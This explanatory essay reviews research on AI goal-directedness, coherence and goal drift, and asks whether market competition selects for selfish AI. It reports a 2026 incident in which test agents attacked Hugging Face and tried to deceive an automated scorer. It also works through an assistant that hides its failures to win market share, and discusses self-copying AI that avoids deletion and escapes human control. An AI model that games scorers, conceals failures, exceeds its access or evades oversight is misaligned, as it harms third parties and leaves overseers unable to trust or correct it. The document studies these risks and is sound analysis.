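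Developers can try to influence what a model learns from a reward by changing how they describe the task. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes asking for an unwanted trait during training to suppress it later. Cheating earns the same reward whether or not the prompt asks for it, but a model that cheats only because it was asked should stop when the request is removed. The method may still leave the unwanted behaviour in place for certain situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, so a model could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.

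### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about the goals of more capable systems. OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than a wish to steal the answers.

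Because of a mistake, many of the agents had exercises they could not pass honestly. They had already found an illegitimate way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check their method, and they looked for ways to deceive it.

This resembles the pursuit of reward much more than anything the CoinRun agents did. Here the agents sought a passing score, whether or not they had done the exercise. But they were mistaken about the scoring. OpenAI's scorer had no such check, so the answers they already had would have been enough. Some agents also risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each was pursuing its own score. METR reports that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, which fits a mixture of tendencies better than a single goal.

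METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't infer from its findings which rewards produced it. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and on written reasoning that may be incomplete. Whenever METR saw agents reason about altering their records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is not evidence of the hidden long-term goal that deceptive alignment requires, although an agent with such a goal might not have written it down.

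## How consistently do current models pursue goals?

Language models mostly pursue the goals people give them, but they often use less than their full ability, and their mistakes tend to vary between attempts. There is much less evidence that they have goals of their own that persist across tasks. Most of the studies below tested models from 2025 or earlier, and more capable models now exist.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

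The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in saying that a system has a goal when this helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They take a possible goal and work out how a system would behave if it achieved that goal to some degree but was otherwise as random as possible. The randomness keeps other assumptions out of the prediction. For a single choice, the predicted probability of an action a is proportional to

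exp(β × expected utility of a)

If β is zero, the prediction is that the system acts at random. The larger β is, the more often it should choose the best action. MacDermott and colleagues pick the β that best fits the behaviour, then measure how much better this prediction is than a random guess:

score = average of ln P(action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of actions)

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choice is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just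 as predictable.

When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, even the best possible behaviour got a lower score for reaching it. Under their measure, as under Yudkowsky's measure in bits, a result that is easy to get by chance is weak evidence of optimisation.

The score depends heavily on which goals the researchers consider. Any fixed behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way, as with the bottle cap, so the goal has to concern something other than the system's own actions. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so scoring it on that text would reveal little. Researchers would have to look at an effect of the text, such as a change in readers' opinions.

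A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. A hungry mouse with a poor sense of smell might often go the wrong way.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

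The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used the results to simulate the towers it would build if it measured every block that accurately.

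Two blocks picked at random from four make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres but averages only 16.2, it gains 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.8, so its goal-directedness is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building an arrangement the researchers specified, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement itself.

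The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. Encouragement made only a modest difference. When told to "really go for it", Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

The longer conversation doesn't fully explain these results, because Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one conversation than when they managed the whole task themselves. Training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short. In that case, a model that stops measuring early might be balancing the user's goal against brevity, much as an animal balances food against effort.

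Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because these models often made up the environment's responses. Their results may therefore not apply to the leading models of 2026.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave their models no task to complete. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ² to fit the answers:

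P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) ÷ √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

The function Φ converts the gap in utility into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent and a gap of 1 gives 84 per cent.

Larger models were more decisive and fitted the formula better. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle, which a money pump could exploit, in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, as the coherence theorems require.

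In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

These results are good evidence that large models' answers are not just unrelated opinions. The models also showed some preferences that no developer is likely to have wanted. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

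But consistent answers don't show that a model is pursuing a goal. A model could rank outcomes consistently without pursuing any of them if it had learned from text which ones people usually consider better. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' preferences resemble one another because of shared training data.

The method also hides some inconsistency. If a model always picks the first option, averaging its answers over both orders makes it look indifferent. The forced choice doesn't let a model answer that it has no preference. The test of fit counts only which outcome the model chose more often, so choosing an outcome 55 per cent of the time counts the same as choosing it every time.

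### Are failures systematic or random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. The work came out of a research fellowship programme at Anthropic. It asks whether a model that fails keeps doing the same wrong thing or does something different each time. The researchers ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

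error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Suppose a model's code passes a test in 70 per cent of attempts. The error is 0.3. Bias² makes up 0.09 of that (0.3²) and variance the remaining 0.21, so the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 70 per cent.

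The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions on topics such as being switched off. Across these tasks, errors were more incoherent where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more incoherent.

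The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, and this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser minimising a mathematical function step by step. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. However, training included no competing objective, so this experiment can't show which goal a network would learn when several fit its training.

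Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers. In the software example, averaging ten attempts would cut variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and leave bias² at 0.09, so error-incoherence would fall to about 19 per cent. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

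### Criticisms of the "Hot Mess" result

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure its size. A nearly perfect model can have very incoherent errors, while a broken one that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. In the software example, raising the pass rate from 70 to 90 per cent would also raise error-incoherence from 70 to 90 per cent. This objection is a serious problem for comparisons between models of different ability, but it doesn't explain the effect of longer reasoning, since the long and short attempts were about equally accurate.

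RobertM also points out that a systematic error can come from a lack of ability. A model that has learned a false fact may give the same wrong answer every time without having a wrong goal. Conversely, if a model always measures each block only once, random errors in the readings will make it build different towers on different runs. The measure would count much of the resulting error as variance, even though it comes from the model consistently taking too little care.

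*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the effect of reasoning length. On many questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one could support several. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. This could well explain part of the multiple-choice results, but it applies less obviously to software problems.

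In the discussion of RobertM's critique, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications, particularly for superintelligence, but they still defend the main result. RobertM had argued that AI companies are already putting a lot of effort into building coherent optimisers, meaning systems that can reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. The researchers replied that developers are reducing the total error, whereas the paper is about what kind of error remains.

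They also said that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But it would do so only if the test gave it a reason to. A deceptively aligned model would have good reason to answer science questions correctly, so we can't use these tests to estimate how common such models are.

Hägele and colleagues caution that their tasks had clear right answers. They expect that if training rewards something other than what developers intend, this mismatch will account for most of the error as models become more capable.

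### Do agents keep to a goal over long tasks?

An agent may start with the right goal but gradually abandon it, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. All the agents drifted more when a long task required them to adapt and something in the environment pushed them towards a competing goal. The evidence suggested that agents became more likely to copy patterns in the earlier text as that text grew longer.

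*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models in a stock-trading simulation, where their goal was to maximise a hedge fund's profits. The models mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when the researchers started them with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it, they often continued to drift.

Something similar can happen within a single task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped well when the researchers changed its environment without making the task harder, but that irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

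Resistance to drift makes an agent more useful, but would also make an agent with a harmful goal more dangerous. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that models' inability to pursue a goal steadily over long contexts currently limits the risk from deception.

### Assigned and persistent goals

An assigned goal comes from the instructions for a task, and the model drops it when the instructions change. A persistent goal would influence the model's behaviour across tasks, whatever the instructions.

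MacDermott and colleagues devised a measure that can express this difference. Suppose a robot fetches cheese on half of its runs and avoids it on the other half, exactly as instructed. If we ignore the instructions, the goal of getting cheese doesn't help us predict what the robot does, so the robot scores zero for that goal. It gets the maximum score, 0.69 per choice, for the goal of following the instruction about the cheese. A robot that fetched the cheese whatever its instructions would get the maximum score for the goal of getting cheese.

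| Study | What it measures | Assigned or persistent goal? |
|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | How well a goal predicts behaviour | Either, depending on the goal tested |
| Everitt and colleagues | Use of known abilities on a task | Assigned |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Consistency of stated preferences | Possibly persistent, but mostly from answers to questions |
| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error that varies between attempts | Mostly assigned |
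| *Inherited Goal Drift* | Keeping to an instruction under pressure | Assigned |

The findings are compatible because a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a model's stated preferences between outcomes are very consistent, but it occasionally takes a wrong step. Over a long task it will probably make at least one mistake, in a different place on each run, so most of its failures would look random.

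None of these studies followed a model through many unrelated tasks to see whether it kept bringing about an outcome nobody had asked for, which would be the most direct behavioural test for a persistent goal. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, which is an indirect hint of such a goal. An objective that extends across updates to the weights is one of the conditions for deceptive alignment. However, the ratings were answers to hypothetical questions, and the researchers say they don't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

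## Does competition among deployed AI systems act as natural selection?

Competition among deployed AI systems meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, because companies copy and build on models that succeed and retire those that don't. But the surviving systems need not be selfish. Their traits depend on who selects them and what the selectors can see.

### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. In general terms, they are:

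- variation: members of a population differ from one another
- retention: later members resemble the earlier ones they came from
- differences in fitness: some variants survive and multiply more than others

AI models differ between companies, and fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular use) creates more variants. A copy keeps everything the original learned, and a fine-tuned version keeps most of it. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses data, network designs and training methods that worked before. Models also differ in fitness, since a company runs more copies of a model that many customers pay for and switches off one that few people want.

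Competition among deployed AI systems only loosely resembles natural selection in biology. Purchases increase the number of running copies, but selection carries over to the next generation of models only if developers make the new models resemble the popular ones. Developers can also borrow a feature from a competitor or redesign a model completely. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that this makes AI development a less typical case of Darwinian evolution, since in typical cases most changes are small and pass from parents to offspring.

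### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He also argued that, because companies and states compete, natural selection may shape AI more than developers' intentions do.

A company saves money by handing decisions to AI, and after a year without obvious mistakes it has little reason to keep paying people to check the AI's work. Its rivals then have to do the same or lose business. Companies also give their agents broader goals, such as finding new ways to make money, and don't always know how the agents achieve them. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes do better. A company is also less likely to switch off an agent it can't easily operate without. Hendrycks expects advantages like these to make deceptive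 and power-seeking agents common, even if some developers build well-behaved ones.

He doubts that the usual causes of cooperation among animals would protect people. Animals may help others that can return the favour, but people would have little to offer an AI far more capable than they are. Animals also help relatives, but AI systems are not our relatives.

### From successful products to selfish systems

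The weakest step in this argument is the inference from a product's success to selfishness in the system itself. The website AI Safety Book defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others, which doesn't require a motive. Hendrycks accepts this, and says that an AI that takes over someone's job often behaves selfishly without intending to. By that definition, word processors were selfish when they replaced typists. He warns about systems that mislead people and resist being switched off, which are much more worrying, but strong sales alone don't imply that a system will do either.

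AI Safety Book also claims that selection on AI tends to produce selfish behaviour because it acts on information, where nothing corresponds to altruism between relatives. But information can spread by making its carriers docile. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could describe a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears, but this would not show whether spaniels are selfish.

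"The Selfish Machine?" argues that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses: a broad one, defined by Lewontin's conditions, that includes selection by people, and a narrow one that means blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives. The tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection.

### Breeders and buyers

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has mostly produced friendly animals, because most breeders wanted them. People also decide which AI models to develop, release and retire. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) adds that companies rush to correct chatbots that behave dangerously, and that even hostile states don't want AI that turns on its makers.

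A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for aggression, and an army could select weapons for how well they kill. In both cases, though, the result depends on what the people doing the selecting want.

Fierce competition can also make a technology safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, who care a great deal about crashes. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say that nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. They accept that these outcomes depended on regulation, liability and public demand for safety.

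The aviation example is less reassuring when customers don't bear the harm. Passengers share the risk of a crash, but a company may profit if its agent deceives a competitor or evades a regulation. Buyers may then prefer an agent that obeys them but harms others, unless the law makes this expensive.

### What buyers can't see

Hendrycks's side can also reply that buyers see behaviour and not motives. Darwin noted a similar limit on breeders, who can act "only on external and visible characters". If customers can't tell good work from work that only looks good, they may select for systems whose work looks good.

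Suppose two AI assistants each complete 80 per cent of their tasks. One reports all its failures, while the other conceals half of them and appears to succeed 90 per cent of the time. If each assistant's use grows in proportion to its apparent success, the second gains on the first by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, in every round of purchases. Starting with 1 per cent of the market, it would have about 53 per cent after 40 rounds. The outcome depends on how often people check, because the second assistant would lose ground if more than one in nine of its customers discovered the concealment each round and left.

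Boudry and Friederich consider a version of this objection based on deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its selfish aims. They answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For a Darwinian explanation, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

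This is a good answer to the claim that market competition would create selfishness from nothing, but a weaker answer to the claim that it would spread existing bad behaviour. Training can give a model unintended goals before any customer uses it, for instance by rewarding it for cheating. The assistant that conceals its failures doesn't need a selfish aim, since it may just have learned to sound confident.

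Developers also understand little of what happens inside a neural network. Boudry and Friederich reply that early breeders knew nothing about genes and still controlled what they bred, although their new potatoes sometimes turned out to be poisonous. Unlike a potato, however, an AI system might behave differently when someone is testing it.

### The return of GPT-4o

One case of selection by users occurred in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

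GPT-4o's appeal to users kept it in service, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to survive. This supports the view that people do the selecting, but also Hendrycks's worry that they may select for traits that aren't good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

Developers can also go against demand, as OpenAI did when it withdrew that update and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protest kept an old model available for longer, which is different from making later models resemble it. We also can't infer from a single case how strongly demand shapes models in general.

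### A model of selection by reward

A mathematical model by Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, makes the result depend explicitly on what the environment rewards. Many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule that forbids it. In each generation the environment rewards one of these actions. Every copy that chose it leaves m new copies, and the others leave none. If a share f of the copies choose the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability p, the long-run growth rate is

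ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The long-run growth rate is highest when f equals p. Suppose p is 0.8 and m is 2. If 80 per cent of the copies choose the task, the population grows by about 21 per cent per generation in the long run. If 95 per cent do, it grows by only about 5 per cent. If all of them do, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, which takes five generations on average. A gambler who stakes everything on every bet goes bankrupt for the same reason.

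The result holds only if all the copies face the same outcome. If each copy had a different customer who judged it independently, the population would grow fastest by always choosing the task. Many purchases are closer to that case, so a market may favour systems that do whatever most customers reward and fail to serve the minority who care about the rule.

In a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, selection favours agents that always choose the task, whatever objectives their designers gave them. Brennan and colleagues conclude that a high score in such an environment is no evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

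They also consider an agent that learns from experience, which they call socialisation when people provide the rewards. It starts with no preference, and after n experiences of a situation, k of which rewarded the task, it chooses the task with probability

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 100 experiences in which people never reward the task, this probability is about 1 per cent. If the agent then moves to an environment that always rewards the task, the probability reaches one half after another 100 experiences. But an observer who checks one decision per experience is more likely than not to see a violation within 12 experiences. An agent that gives recent experiences more weight can lose its good habits much faster, however long it spent learning them.

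Brennan and colleagues tested this with small neural networks in 144 artificial situations. For 20,000 rounds, the rewards imitated human judgements, and in 60 situations the rewards never favoured breaking the rule. For the next 3,000 rounds, the environment always rewarded doing the task. Networks that learned to predict the rewarded action, and kept retraining on their whole history, broke the rule in those 60 situations about 12 per cent of the time by the end. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after an average of 3.5 experiences per situation.

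By contrast, networks trained by reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always taking whichever action usually earned the reward, instead of matching how often each action earned it. They kept obeying the rule with full retraining on past experience, but without full retraining they always broke it after about 10 experiences per situation.

These experiments don't establish that language models behave the same way, as Brennan and colleagues acknowledge. Their model assumes that the environment always rewards the right copies, and leaves out agents that manipulate whoever is judging them. It therefore supports the claim that selection follows rewards, but we can't use it to estimate how often real buyers would reward a system that deceived them.

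### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about feral AI systems, which reproduce without human supervision. If such systems varied and competed for computing time and money, nobody would be selecting for docility. Systems better at copying themselves and avoiding deletion would become more common, even if no developer wanted them.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to Stuff South Africa, they accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely but warn that an AI could always escape it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. They also expect AI to evolve quickly, because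 it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of waiting for useful mutations.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection among highly intelligent systems would stay blind, because such systems could plan their own successors. That is plausible if one system controls the process, but if many systems compete, planning wouldn't stop selection, because those that planned to make the most copies of themselves would still come to outnumber the rest.
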